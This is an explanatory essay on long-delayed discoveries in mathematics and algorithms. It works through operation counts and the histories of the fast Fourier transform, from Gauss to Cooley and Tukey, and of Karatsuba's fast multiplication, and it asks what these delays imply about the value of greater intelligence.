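# Long-delayed discoveries in algorithms and mathematics, and what they say about the value of more intelligence

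## What makes a discovery late, and how the cost of an algorithm is counted

Most scientific discoveries have to wait for something physical, such as a telescope or a purer chemical. Some results in mathematics and computer science need only pen and paper, yet a few were still found a century or more after somebody could have worked them out. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a way to multiply long numbers in fewer steps than the method taught in school. *Algorithms Illuminated* (Roughgarden, 2022) traces the method's key trick to Carl Friedrich Gauss in the early nineteenth century.

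If thought was the bottleneck in such cases, a more intelligent researcher might have made the discovery sooner. If such delays are common, better thinking could probably get much more from what people know today.

### Dating a delay

The economist Alex Tabarrok gave late discoveries their usual name in a 2010 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Ideas Behind Their Time*. He used the phrase for ideas that people could have had much earlier. By contrast, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer was ahead of its time, and calculus was of its time, since Newton and Leibniz both found it. Tabarrok's examples of late ideas include randomised clinical trials, which he can imagine Aristotle or one of his students recommending. He suggests that such ideas might be hard to get going because whoever proposes one has to explain why, if it is so good, nobody has done it before.

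The narrower class that matters here is the *thinking-limited discovery*, a result that people could reach by reasoning or calculation from what they already knew, with no new experiment, material or instrument. Trials need patients, so they fall outside it. Daily Nous' *Philosophical Ideas Behind Their Time (updated)*, a 2026 discussion on a philosophy news site, gives a clear possible example. Under a definition that goes back to Plato, knowledge is believing something true with good justification. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in which a person has a justified belief that is true only by luck. For example, someone might read the correct time off a stopped clock. The counterexamples don't seem to depend on anything people learned in the intervening 2,300 years.

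How late a discovery was is measured from its *earliest feasible date*, the first date at which everything it depends on was available. The *discovery lag* is the time from then until someone first finds the result. Tabarrok discusses powered flight in the second part of Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026). Engines with enough power for their weight appeared around 1880, so he puts the earliest feasible date in the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, so the lag was about fifteen years.

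Further delays often follow the first finding of a result. The *recognition lag* is the time from the first finding until the people who could use the result know of it and see its value. Gauss had the method of least squares, a way of fitting a curve to scattered measurements, in 1795, but astronomers first read about it in 1805, when Adrien-Marie Legendre published it. The *adoption lag* is the time from recognition until the result is in regular use. A programmer may know and value a faster method for years before rewriting the software that uses the old one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks likewise treats the step from a well-engineered product to mass adoption as a separate time scale.

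*Slack* is the part of a delay that more or better thinking could have removed with everything else unchanged. It can be much smaller than the delay. The Wright brothers spent years building and flying gliders. If they had been more intelligent, they might have needed fewer gliders, but they would still have needed some.

Delays are easy to misclassify. The first commenter on the Daily Nous post pointed out that Gettier-style examples in Indian philosophy go back to about 770 CE. If those count, the discovery lag shrinks to a little over 1,100 years, and the next twelve centuries become a recognition lag among European philosophers, who had not read their Indian counterparts. Either more brilliant Europeans or a translator might have shortened the recognition lag.

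### When a wait counts as long

In *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, an essay on his blog The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford sets out demanding standards for showing that something could have come earlier. Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, had grown tired of people claiming, after a brief look at an old gadget, that the Romans could have had an industrial revolution.

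Judging whether an invention was late requires defining exactly what the invention is. In the first century, Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven spinning ball, which people call a steam engine. Crawford cites an estimate that James Watt's engine produced 250,000 times more torque. He counts a device too weak to do any work as a demonstration, and its date is little evidence of when the useful machine became possible.

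One must then rule out every part, material and manufacturing process as the missing piece, which is easy to get wrong. Crawford had described the first forerunner of the bicycle as wood with iron tyres, both ancient technologies, until Nick Szabo told him that it reportedly used brass bearings, which are much newer and may have been essential. Several candidates on Crawford's list at The Roots of Progress have the same problem. The hard part of the wheel, for example, is the axle, which may have required metal tools. The flying shuttle, a weaving device from 1733, is a stronger candidate, because the historian Anton Howes looked for a technological, economic, legal or social barrier to inventing it earlier and found none.

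*When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, Crawford's later essay from The Roots of Progress, counts the delay only from when an invention is both technically possible and wanted at a price somebody will pay. Crawford had long found it odd that navies had no flag-based messaging system until the late 1700s, since flags are simple and admirals badly needed such a system. Howes then observed that sailors can't read flags at a distance without a telescope on board, so the delay starts much later.

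Even then some delay is normal, because people have to get the idea, find the time and try things that fail. The normal delay depends on how many people are looking, how well they communicate, how large the reward is, and whether the subject is taboo. As a rough guide, Crawford is not surprised by a delay of many years for a recent invention, several decades for one from the eighteenth or nineteenth century, or centuries for an earlier one. He thinks of invention as a random process whose rate depends on these conditions, but leaves the formal model to others.

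How long a problem stays unsolved depends heavily on how many people are working on it. As a simplified example, suppose one person has a 1% chance of solving a problem in any given year. The chance that it is still unsolved after fifty years is 0.99^50, or about 60%, so a fifty-year wait would not be surprising. With ten such people working independently, the chance falls to 0.99^500, which is below 1%, so a fifty-year wait would need an explanation. If nobody works on the problem, it stays unsolved however easy it is.

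One of Crawford's readers objected that people could use a model like this to excuse any delay, since they can always point to some cultural restriction. The objection seems right for explanations that appeal to the general mood of a period, but it is weaker against those that name a particular missing thing, because a historian can check whether, for example, ships carried telescopes.

The parts needed for a thinking-limited discovery are concepts and notation, which are easy to overlook because finished mathematics looks inevitable. In a comment on a Daily Nous post, Eric Steinhart calls these "symbolic technologies" and notes that they build on one another; writing numbers by position, for instance, needs a zero and a good deal of standardisation in how people write. "Anyone could have thought of it" is therefore a nearly useless test. The post's own test is what could reasonably have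 been expected of particular people in their culture and time, which it describes as fuzzy.

The second gate also has to be restated for algorithms. A theorem may be worth having for its own sake, but a faster algorithm is useful mainly to people whose calculations are large enough for the speedup to be noticeable. Working out how large they must be takes some arithmetic.

### Counting operations

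An algorithm is a set of exact rules for solving a computational problem. Its *operation count* is the number of elementary steps it performs, as a function of the size of the input. Counting steps rather than seconds allows algorithms to be compared regardless of the speed of the machine or person carrying them out.

Roughgarden counts the steps in school multiplication, where a step is adding two single digits, multiplying two single digits, or attaching a zero to a number. To multiply two n-digit numbers, a pupil writes one row for each digit of the second number. Each row takes n multiplications and at most 2n additions for the carries, so at most 3n steps. The n rows together take at most 3n² steps, and adding them up takes at most about as many again. The total is at most 6n².

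The square matters more than the 6, because doubling the length of the numbers quadruples the work whatever the constant is. Computer scientists write this growth rate as O(n²), meaning that for large inputs the count is at most some fixed multiple of n².

Many of the best algorithms take a number of steps that grows like n log n instead. The base-2 logarithm used here is roughly the number of times you can halve n before reaching 1, which is about 10 for a thousand and about 20 for a million. *Growth Rates* (Bloch, 2006) reproduces a table from Steven Skiena's algorithms textbook that shows the difference in running time on a machine performing a billion steps a second.

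| Input size n | n log n: steps | n log n: time | n²: steps | n²: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10,000 | 0.01 milliseconds | 1 million | 1 millisecond |
| 1,000,000 | about 20 million | 20 milliseconds | 1 trillion | 16.7 minutes |

The slower algorithm takes 100 times as many steps as the faster one in the first row and 50,000 times as many in the second. A person doing one step every ten seconds, without sleep, would need 28 hours instead of almost four months for the first row. The second would take six years instead of 317,000, and before computers nobody would have attempted even the six-year calculation.

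Faster machines make the better algorithm more valuable. In one second, Bloch's machine can handle an input of size about 31,600 with an n² method and about 40 million with an n log n method. On a machine a hundred times faster, the n² limit rises tenfold, to about 316,000, while the n log n limit rises to roughly 3 billion.

Clever methods can be slower on small problems, because they tend to need extra bookkeeping. In the university lecture slides *CSE 417 Algorithms*, Ruzzo supposes that each step of the n log n method takes ten times as long as a step of the plain method. At n = 10, the n log n method then takes about three times as long overall. At 100 it is 1.5 times as fast, at 1,000 ten times, and at a million about 5,000 times. Someone who only had problems of size 10 would have no reason to look for the n log n method, and would be right to reject it if shown it.

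### Divide and conquer

Many fast algorithms get their speed from a strategy called *divide and conquer*. They split a problem into smaller independent problems of the same kind, solve each by the same method, and combine the answers (Erickson, 2017, *Recursion*). The splitting continues until the pieces are small enough to solve trivially.

Ruzzo uses sorting to show why this saves work even though all the pieces still need solving. Suppose a crude method needs n² steps to put n items in order. We can instead split the list in half, sort each half with the crude method, and merge the sorted halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. The merge takes about n steps, so the total is 2(n/2)² + n, or n²/2 + n. For a thousand items, that is 501,000 steps instead of a million. Sorting a list half as long takes a quarter of the work, so sorting both halves takes half the work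 of sorting the whole list.

Two rounds of halving make the method almost four times as fast, and three rounds almost eight times. Halving until each piece holds one item gives merge sort, which John von Neumann proposed in 1945. There are log n rounds, and the merging in each round takes about n steps, so the whole sort takes about n log n steps. The pieces needn't be equal. Even a single split into a tenth and nine tenths reduces the number of steps to 0.82n² + n, though splitting off one item at a time saves almost nothing.

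The same reasoning gives a rule for the cost of any method of this kind. Say the method turns a problem of size n into *a* problems of half the size, plus cheap work for splitting and combining that costs some constant c times n. Writing T(n) for the total cost,

T(n) = a · T(n/2) + c · n.

After i rounds of halving there are aⁱ problems, each of size n/2ⁱ, so the cheap work in that round comes to c · n · (a/2)ⁱ. When a is 2, every round costs the same, and the total is the n log n of merge sort. When a is larger than 2, each round costs more than the one before, and the last round, with its enormous number of tiny problems, dominates the bill. The number of tiny problems is a multiplied by itself log₂ n times, which equals n raised to the power log₂ a. So the cost grows like

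n^(log₂ a).

Doubling n multiplies the total work by about a, which is how n raised to the power log₂ a behaves. The exponent is still log₂ a when the work of combining the results grows like n^k, as long as a is larger than 2^k.

Splitting a problem into four half-size problems gives an exponent of log₂ 4 = 2, which is no improvement for a task that already takes on the order of n² steps. Splitting it into three lowers the exponent to log₂ 3, about 1.585. When combining the results takes on the order of n² steps, eight half-size problems give n³ and seven give about n^2.807.

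Eliminating one sub-problem in four saves 25% in a single round, and the saving compounds because it applies again inside every sub-problem. An input of size 1,024 can be halved ten times, after which four-way splitting has produced 1,048,576 tiny problems and three-way splitting 59,049, less than 6% as many. At size 8 the figures are 64 and 27, and the extra additions usually needed to eliminate the fourth sub-problem reduce the saving further.

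## The fast Fourier transform, from Gauss in 1805 to Cooley and Tukey in 1965

The fast Fourier transform, or FFT, is a quick way to find which frequencies make up a signal. James Cooley, a numerical analyst at IBM, and the statistician John Tukey published it in April 1965, and within a few years engineers were using it on sound, images and earthquake records. Historians later found the same method in a treatise that Gauss wrote in 1805. Several people published all or much of the method between 1805 and 1965, but hardly anyone noticed.

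### What the transform computes

Suppose a seismograph measures ground movement N times at equal intervals. The discrete Fourier transform describes those N readings as a constant plus a sum of waves, the first of which fits into the record exactly once, the second twice, and so on. It gives each wave's height and the position of its peaks. Almost the same formula turns the waves back into the readings, so the transform loses no information.

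Call the readings x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. The coefficient for the wave that fits k times is

X(k) = x₀ + x₁·W^k + x₂·W^(2k) + … + x_(N−1)·W^((N−1)k),

where W is the complex number cos(2π/N) − i·sin(2π/N). Multiplying by W amounts to turning through one Nth of a circle. The complex numbers only serve to keep a cosine and a sine together in one symbol, and Gauss's treatise does without them.

The direct method takes N multiplications for each of the N coefficients. If a multiplication and its addition count as one step, that makes N² steps, or a million for a thousand readings. Much of this work is repetition, because the powers of W repeat in a cycle of N values, and the direct method uses those values N² times. The FFT reorganises the sum so that it can use one intermediate result for many coefficients.

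A faster transform also speeds up calculations that don't look like Fourier analysis. Cooley (1987), in *The Re-Discovery of the Fast Fourier Transform Algorithm*, singles out convolution, a moving weighted average like the one a filter uses to remove hiss from a recording. Computing it directly also takes about N² steps. One can instead transform the signal and the weights, multiply the two results number by number, and transform back, so nearly all the steps are in the transforms.

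### Splitting the sum

Let N be a product of two whole numbers, N₁ × N₂. Deal the readings out like cards into N₂ groups, so that group r gets reading r and every N₂th reading after it. Each group then holds N₁ readings. The reading in place q of group r has the number j = r + N₂·q, and its factor in the sum breaks into two parts:

W^(jk) = W^(rk) · (W^N₂)^(qk).

The number W^N₂ is a turn through one N₁th of a circle, which is exactly what a transform of N₁ readings uses. So the second part belongs to an ordinary, shorter transform of the group. If Y_r(k) stands for the result of that shorter transform, the full coefficient is

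X(k) = Y₀(k) + W^k·Y₁(k) + W^(2k)·Y₂(k) + … ,

with one term for each group. The factors W^(rk) correct for the fact that group r starts r places late. Engineers call them "twiddle factors", a name from Gordon Sande, one of Tukey's students.

The saving comes from the short transforms. Y_r(k) starts repeating after N₁ values of k, because a whole number of extra turns changes nothing, so each group needs only N₁ results instead of N. That costs N₁² steps per group, or N × N₁ for all N₂ groups. Assembling the N coefficients from N₂ terms each costs another N × N₂. The total is

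N(N₁ + N₂).

For a thousand readings split as 25 × 40, this gives 65,000 steps instead of a million.

If N₁ or N₂ can be factored, the same trick works on the shorter transforms, and each factor p adds N × p steps. When N is a power of two, there are log₂ N factors of 2, so the total is 2N log₂ N. For 1,024 readings, that is 20,480 steps, compared with 1,048,576 for computing the transform directly. Merge sort has the same recurrence, in which a problem of size N becomes two problems of half the size plus work proportional to N.

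Halving has another small advantage. Adding N/2 to k rotates W^k by half a turn, which only changes its sign, so the coefficients X(k) and X(k + N/2) are the sum and the difference of the same two numbers, Y₀(k) and W^k·Y₁(k). Both coefficients therefore need only one multiplication between them, which reduces the multiplications for 1,024 readings to 5,120.

### Gauss and the asteroid Pallas

Gauss wanted a smooth curve through a handful of positions of Pallas, an asteroid that astronomers had known for only three years. His example, which MathWorks' *Polynomial Interpolation Using FFT* reuses as a software demonstration, has twelve positions spaced 30 degrees apart. The values are in minutes of arc, sixtieths of a degree, north or south of the celestial equator. In Gauss's *Theoria interpolationis methodo nova tractata* he deals them into three groups of four:

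| Angles | Values | Mean | Coefficient of cos x | Coefficient of sin x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 408, 10, 1238, 1462 | 779.5 | −415.0 | −726.0 |
| 30°, 120°, 210°, 300° | 89, 338, 1511, 1183 | 780.2 | −404.5 | −721.4 |
| 60°, 150°, 240°, 330° | −66, 807, 1583, 804 | 782.0 | −413.5 | −713.3 |
| All twelve | | 780.6 | −411.0 | −720.2 |

The first row needs only two half-differences: 408 minus 1238, halved, is −415.0, and 10 minus 1462, halved, is −726.0. In the second row, the same half-differences are −711 and −422.5, but this group starts 30 degrees late. Rotating the pair by 30 degrees gives the −404.5 and −721.4 in the table. This rotation applies the twiddle factor, although Gauss gets the same numbers by using the true angles in his cosines from the start.

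The three means differ slightly. A wave that repeats four times around the circle has the same value at all four points of a group, so the group's mean includes it. That value differs from group to group, so Gauss can run a three-point transform on the means to separate the true average, 780.6, from a small fourfold wave, −1.1 cos 4x − 1.0 sin 4x. He treats the other columns the same way and gets a curve through all twelve positions. It begins 780.6 − 411.0 cos x − 720.2 sin x, and the remaining terms are small.

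The direct method takes 12² = 144 steps, while the split takes 12 × (4 + 3) = 84, about 42% fewer. Both counts are a little high for someone working by hand, who skips multiplications by 0 and 1, but the proportion is roughly right. Rockmore (1999) adds that fewer calculations also leave fewer opportunities for error, which matters a great deal in hand calculation.

Gauss had the general method, which worked for any composite number of points N, and he saw that the smaller transforms could be split again. He did this before Joseph Fourier presented the work on heat that gave the transform its name. He didn't calculate how the saving grows with N, and he had little reason to, since nobody would compute a thousand-point transform by hand.

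Gauss also didn't publish the method. His treatise came out in 1866, eleven years after his death, in the third volume of his collected works. It was in Latin, its title described a new method of interpolation, and its symbols were rows of letters with one, two or three primes. Heinrich Burkhardt described the method in a German encyclopedia of mathematics in 1904, with no visible effect. Cooley looked for forerunners after 1965, and the historian Herman Goldstine pointed him to the treatise in the 1970s. Cooley got a copy but couldn't read the Latin. He guessed from the formulas that it probably led to the FFT, and put it aside for his retirement. Michael Heideman, a graduate student at Rice University working with Don Johnson and Sidney Burrus, eventually had it translated. *Notes on the FFT* (Burrus, 1997) dates Gauss's description to 1805.

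### The versions in between

Heideman also found many people who had used such shortcuts in the nineteenth century. In 1828 the Italian astronomer Francesco Carlini published one for studying how air pressure varies with the time of day, using twelve values. From 1846 Archibald Smith worked out tables for correcting ships' compasses, which are deflected by the iron in the hull. His instructions covered observations on 4, 8, 16 or 32 points of the compass. These methods were written for particular numbers of values, and they appeared in a memoir on barometers and an Admiralty handbook, where a mathematician was unlikely to look for a general method. Ships' officers didn't need a larger version either, since the compass has only 32 points.

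Carl Runge, a German mathematician, came closer. His papers of 1903 and 1905 showed how to exploit the symmetries of sines and cosines when calculating by hand. For example, an angle and its negative have the same cosine, so one can add the two readings first and multiply once. That halves the work, but there are only a few such symmetries, so the number of operations still grows like N². *Intro FFT*, a handout from the University of Rhode Island, contrasts this with the doubling trick, which relies on waves repeating and can be repeated for as long as N can be halved. A textbook that Runge wrote with Hermann König in 1924 does contain the doubling trick but, according to Cooley, doesn't give it much prominence.

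Karl Stumpff's German handbook of the late 1930s gave schemes for computing transforms of various sizes. In a few places he showed how to build a larger transform from smaller ones, but he left the general case to the reader.

In 1948 Llewellyn Thomas, a physicist who worked for IBM at Columbia University, needed to do a large Fourier calculation on punched-card machines. He found Stumpff's scheme in the library and generalised it, and in 1963 he published the result in a paper on using computers in physics. Thomas had been Cooley's thesis adviser and was a colleague of the man who would soon bring Cooley the problem, but neither Cooley nor that colleague knew about Thomas's method.

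Thomas's method also differed slightly in requiring the factors of N to have no common divisor, as with 3 and 4. I. J. Good, a British statistician and wartime codebreaker, published the same idea, fully developed, in 1958. The restriction eliminates the twiddle factors, but Cooley points out that it also means the factors of N can't all be small. Under the restriction, 1,024 can't be split at all, and 1,000 splits only into 8 × 125, which takes 133,000 steps. The unrestricted method splits 1,000 into 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 5 × 5 and takes 21,000.

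The nearest miss came in 1942. Gordon Danielson and Cornelius Lanczos were analysing how liquids scatter X-rays, with desk calculators, and they had the doubling method complete. They saw that a transform with twice as many readings took only slightly more than twice the labour. They even gave times:

| Coefficients | Time given in 1942 | If time grew like n² | If time grew like n log n |
|---|---|---|---|
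| 8 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 16 | 25 minutes | 40 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 32 | 60 minutes | 160 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 64 | 140 minutes | 640 minutes | 160 minutes |

Each time is exactly twice the previous one, plus an extra 5, 10 and then 20 minutes. This is the merge-sort recurrence again, and it fits so neatly that the figures are probably estimates rather than measured times. If the pattern continued, 1,024 coefficients would take about 59 hours. If the time instead grew like n² from the same starting point, they would take 114 days of work around the clock.

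Danielson and Lanczos didn't keep halving the transform. They wrote that "If desired, this reduction process can be applied twice or three times", which Cooley finds strange, since they could have gone on to any power of two. They valued the method about as much for catching mistakes as for saving labour, because the two half-size transforms should nearly agree if the readings are dense enough and the arithmetic is right. This was a sensible view for a problem with 64 coefficients. They also published in the *Journal of the Franklin Institute*, a respected general science journal that few numerical analysts read.

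Lanczos had a second chance to draw attention to the 1942 algorithm when he published a textbook, *Applied Analysis*, in 1956. By then there were electronic computers to run it on, but the book mentions the 1942 paper only in a few words and a footnote.

Philip Rudnick, at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego, did read the paper, and had programmed its method before Cooley and Tukey's paper appeared. When Cooley later asked why he hadn't published, Rudnick said he had only wanted a program to analyse his data. At about the same time Lloyd Welch, a mathematician at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in Pasadena, worked out an FFT from scratch because somebody there needed one, and wrote it up only in internal reports. Roger Hockney used a form of it to solve equations in physics before he had seen any of the FFT papers. Cooley heard of several more discoveries and assumed there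 were others.

### How it got out, 1963 to 1965

In 1963 the physicist Richard Garwin worked at IBM and served with Tukey on the President's Science Advisory Committee. Garwin (2006) recalls in *Innovation for Fun and Profit* that he liked to sit next to Tukey, and at one meeting he saw Tukey writing sums of cosines. Garwin had just run a computer simulation of 20,000 nuclear spins in solid helium-3, and finding the regular pattern in the result would have taken hours of expensive machine time. Tukey told him that for a Fourier transform of N points, if N is a product a × b, the number of operations falls from N² to N(a + b), and repeating the step makes it proportional to N log N.

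It is a little unclear where Tukey got this idea. *Intro FFT* says he thought of it during a committee discussion of Soviet nuclear tests. Garwin remembers that Tukey had learned the approach from Good, which seems more likely because Tukey later pointed Cooley to Good's papers. However, the unrestricted factorisation goes beyond Good's work, and Tukey had been teaching the idea in his courses.

Garwin took his notes to IBM's computing centre, where Cooley had recently started, and described the helium problem. Cooley found out only later that Garwin cared much more about detecting underground nuclear explosions from a distance, and also hoped to hear submarines. Cooley didn't see the point of the improvement and gave it less priority than his own research. Garwin kept telephoning him, and sometimes his manager, and eventually got a three-dimensional FFT program. It wrote each result over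 the data it came from, so it needed hardly any extra memory.

The algorithm was published almost by accident. Frank Thomas, a patent attorney who attended the department's mathematics seminars, wondered whether IBM could patent it. Cooley called Tukey to ask if it was new, and Tukey referred him to Good and two other statisticians, George Box and Frank Yates. Yates had a method for analysing experiments with many two-way choices, which also works by repeatedly adding and subtracting pairs. Numeric Insight's *the fft is fifty* (2015) notes that the 1965 paper opens by crediting Yates and never uses the word "fast".

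After that call IBM decided to put the algorithm in the public domain. The plan was for two colleagues to design a device to run it and for Cooley to publish a paper with a footnote about the device. He sent a draft to Tukey and invited him to be co-author. Tukey made some changes, and the two otherwise collaborated only through a few telephone calls. *Mathematics of Computation*, a journal that numerical analysts did read, printed the paper eight months after receiving it.

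By 1965, many people needed a fast Fourier transform. Electronic computers had been in practical use for only about twelve years and were already running at capacity. Analog-to-digital converters, which turn a varying voltage into numbers, could produce several hundred thousand readings a second. Processing such signals with a computer still seemed silly to many engineers. Oppenheim (2012), in *Algorithm Kings*, repeats a colleague's joke that digital signal processing replaced a resistor and a capacitor with two filters, two converters and a general-purpose computer. Oppenheim calls the 1965 paper the field's "big bang".

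Researchers who had been waiting for a faster method soon got in touch. Tom Stockham at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology telephoned in excitement, because his group had digital methods for speech, music and images that had needed too much computing to be practical. His call was the first evidence of the FFT's value that really impressed Cooley. Lee Alsop, a geophysicist at IBM, tried the FFT on 2,048 readings of an earthquake. He found it faster than the usual method and also more accurate, since less arithmetic means less rounding. IBM bought full-page advertisements about his result. Janine Connes, a French scientist, had infrared measurements of the planets in records of about 512,000 readings. Cooley puts the speed-up for records of that length at about 12,800 times. Even with the FFT, she needed a special program because the data didn't fit into any machine's fast memory.

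Garwin had meanwhile been promoting the algorithm through his contacts. In a talk included in Cooley and Rader (1969), *The 1968 Arden house workshop on fast Fourier transform processing*, he called himself its "entrepreneur and missionary" and argued that publication alone doesn't bring a vastly better technique into wide use. The earlier publications, from Runge's to Good's, support his argument. Garwin (2022), in *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”*, modestly estimates that he probably saved the world a couple of years. That seems about right, since Rudnick, Welch and Hockney were all using versions of the method by the mid-1960s.

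### Whether an earlier FFT could have stopped nuclear testing

Veritasium's *How An Algorithm Could Have Stopped The Nuclear Arms Race* (2022), a popular science video, made a much larger claim about the consequences of the delay. Its argument starts from the treaty of August 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They still allowed underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on how to check for cheating. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviets would accept very few visits. Inspections would have mattered less if seismologists abroad had been able to tell a bomb from an earthquake. Doing that involves analysing frequencies with Fourier transforms, which Gauss had a fast way to compute in 1805.

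Part of this is sound. Garwin did want the FFT for this purpose, and the people responsible for the work adopted it early. McCowan (1967), in *Finite Fourier Transform Theory and Its Application to the Computation of Convolutions*, wrote for Project Vela Uniform, the American programme for detecting underground tests. (The story does get garbled in the retelling. History of Information's *The Cooley-Tukey FFT Algorithm* connects Garwin's motive with the SALT arms talks, which began four years after the paper came out.)

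The argument's weak point is its assumption that slow Fourier transforms were the obstacle. Alsop's earthquake record had 2,048 readings, so the direct method needs about 4.2 million steps. At 10,000 steps a second, a cautious figure for a large computer around 1960, that takes seven minutes. The FFT takes under five seconds. The difference matters a great deal to anyone processing every tremor from every station, but a government that suspected a particular tremor could have waited seven minutes. In 1953 Cooley had also programmed a method for Tukey that estimated the strength of each frequency without a large Fourier transform, because large transforms took so much computation.

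Detecting nuclear tests also required things that no algorithm could supply. The standard seismograph stations that the United States began setting up around the world in 1961 recorded on photographic paper, so somebody had to turn the traces into numbers before a computer could use them. Seismologists also needed good records of both explosions and earthquakes to learn which features distinguish them. A country might also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a "big hole" method that Garwin discusses in the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Richard Garwin* (2004). A fast transform lets a computer analyse a weak signal with less computation, but only if a station has recorded the signal.

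The best evidence against the claim comes from the years after 1965, when the negotiators' advisers had the FFT. The seismologist Lynn Sykes said in an interview with The Verge Today that the technology for detecting and verifying underground tests has existed since 1969. Sykes and Jack Evernden argued in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (1982) that seismic networks could monitor a total ban with high reliability, even against a country that went to extremes to hide small explosions. Yet governments did not finish negotiating a comprehensive ban until 1996, and the US Senate refused to ratify it in 1999. If verification had been the main obstacle, the 27 years between 1969 and 1996 would be hard to explain.

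There may have been a special chance of agreement in 1963, when the two sides had narrowed their disagreement to about three inspections a year against seven, and that chance may have been gone by 1969. An earlier FFT could have helped only if it had been in routine use by about 1960, with digital records to run it on, and if the remaining dispute was about seismology rather than about letting foreigners into the Soviet Union or wanting to go on testing. It might have improved the odds slightly, but the video's title claims far more.

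### Where the 160 years went

Gauss already had the method in 1805, so all of the discovery lag came before him and none of it falls between 1805 and 1965. The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut published a transform formula for cosines in 1754, so the ingredients were available for about fifty years at most before Gauss combined them. Very few people were fitting waves to evenly spaced data then, so a fifty-year wait is not surprising.

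Programmers at MIT, IBM and the test-detection project were using the FFT within two or three years of Cooley and Tukey's 1965 paper.

The whole 160 years therefore count as recognition lag, but conditions changed over that time. For the first 61 years the treatise was unpublished. For the next 87, up to about 1953, anyone could have read it, but nearly everyone who might have used it was calculating by hand. On the 1942 timings, a person computing 64 coefficients could have finished in 140 minutes instead of more than ten hours, which would have been useful to some laboratories. With 12 values, as in most of the nineteenth-century work, the method would have saved perhaps an hour now and then.

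The last twelve years of the delay mattered most, because computers were running and people were avoiding calculations that the doubling method, in print since 1942, would have made easy. The period is seventeen years if counted from Thomas's punched-card calculation in 1948. Attitude was partly to blame. Cooley recalls somebody asking a professor of numerical analysis in 1952 why anyone should work on faster algorithms now that computers were so fast. Reading habits also contributed, and a good librarian might have fixed those.

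It is harder to say how much of the delay more intelligence would have prevented. Lanczos had the algorithm in his 1942 paper but passed over it in 1956. Tukey spent part of 1953 on a clever way to avoid large Fourier transforms, and didn't tell Garwin how to compute them efficiently until about 1963. Both were among the best applied mathematicians of their time. An even better one might have worked out the method in 1953 from what was already known, about a decade earlier.

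## Karatsuba's fast multiplication of whole numbers, 1960

Gauss's fast transform was in print for 99 years before it came into general use. Fast multiplication differs because nobody seems to have had anything better than the school method until 1960, so any delay was in the discovery itself.

### Three products instead of four

The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which is why its cost grows like n².

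Now cut each number in half. If m is half the number of digits, the first number is a·10^m + b and the second is c·10^m + d. Their product is

ac·10^(2m) + (ad + bc)·10^m + bd.

Multiplying by a power of ten only attaches zeros, so nearly all the work is in the four half-size products ac, ad, bc and bd. So far this is the school method in a different order, and it saves nothing. But the answer only needs the sum of ad and bc, and Karatsuba noticed that

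ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd.

The calculation needs ac and bd anyway, so one new product replaces two.

*Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* (Murtagh, 2026) uses the example 1,234 × 5,678, with a = 12, b = 34, c = 56 and d = 78. The three products are ac = 672, bd = 2,652 and (a + b)(c + d) = 46 × 134 = 6,164. Subtracting the first two from the third gives the middle term, 2,840. The answer is then 6,720,000 + 284,000 + 2,652 = 7,006,652.

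Each two-digit product can use the same trick, so Murtagh counts nine single-digit products instead of 16. That is slightly too low as it stands, because 56 + 78 has three digits. Subtracting instead of adding fixes it:

ad + bc = ac + bd − (a − b)(c − d).

Both differences are now −22, their product is 484, and 672 + 2,652 − 484 is again 2,840. The half-size products are 12 × 56, 34 × 78 and 22 × 22, and each takes exactly three single-digit multiplications.

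Using three half-size products instead of four at each level of the recursion makes the number of steps grow like n^(log₂ 3), or about n^1.585. Doubling the length of the numbers therefore roughly triples the work.

### The seminar in Moscow

Karatsuba recounted the discovery in *The complexity of computations* (1995). In 1960 Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the century's leading mathematicians, organised a seminar at Moscow State University on mathematical problems in cybernetics, where he conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers always takes at least on the order of n² steps. People had multiplied for thousands of years without finding anything faster, so the conjecture must have looked safe. Within a week Karatsuba found a faster method, which disproved it.

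Kolmogorov was very excited. He explained the method at the next meeting, ended the seminar, and went on to lecture about the result at conferences, including the 1962 International Congress of Mathematicians in Stockholm. He also wrote the paper without telling Karatsuba, its main author. *Multiplication of many-digital numbers by automatic computers* (Karatsuba and Ofman, 1962) is two pages long and combines Karatsuba's method with a separate result by Yuri Ofman. The journal received it in February 1962, over a year after the seminar, and Karatsuba learned of it when the reprints arrived. Recognition was still hardly delayed, because Kolmogorov, the person best placed to judge the result's value, had heard it within days.

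### Why nobody found it earlier

The method requires positional notation, subtraction, and the rule for multiplying out brackets. Letters for unknown quantities make the identity much easier to spot, and René Descartes was using them in nearly the modern way by 1637. Taking that as a cautious earliest feasible date gives a discovery lag of 323 years. Somebody could have stated the rule in words in the ninth century, when al-Khwarizmi wrote about both algebra and the Indian numerals, but that seems too much to expect.

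Whether anybody wanted the method is another matter. Count one step for each product of two digits and one for each digit added or subtracted, and ignore carries. The school method then takes about 2n² steps. One round of Karatsuba's method takes three half-size products and about 4n steps of adding and subtracting. If one splits the numbers only while it helps, the totals are:

| Digits in each number | School method | Karatsuba's method | Saving |
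|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 128 | none |
| 12 | 288 | 264 | 8% |
| 24 | 1,152 | 888 | 23% |
| 48 | 4,608 | 2,856 | 38% |
| 96 | 18,432 | 8,952 | 51% |

Karatsuba's method would have slowed down a clerk multiplying six-digit sums of money. Astronomers needed more digits, but from 1614 they had logarithms, which turn a multiplication into an addition and two or three table look-ups. Very few people worked with longer numbers. One was Édouard Lucas, who proved in 1876 that a 39-digit number is prime, which involved repeatedly squaring numbers of about that length. Karatsuba's method might have saved him a good part of the work.

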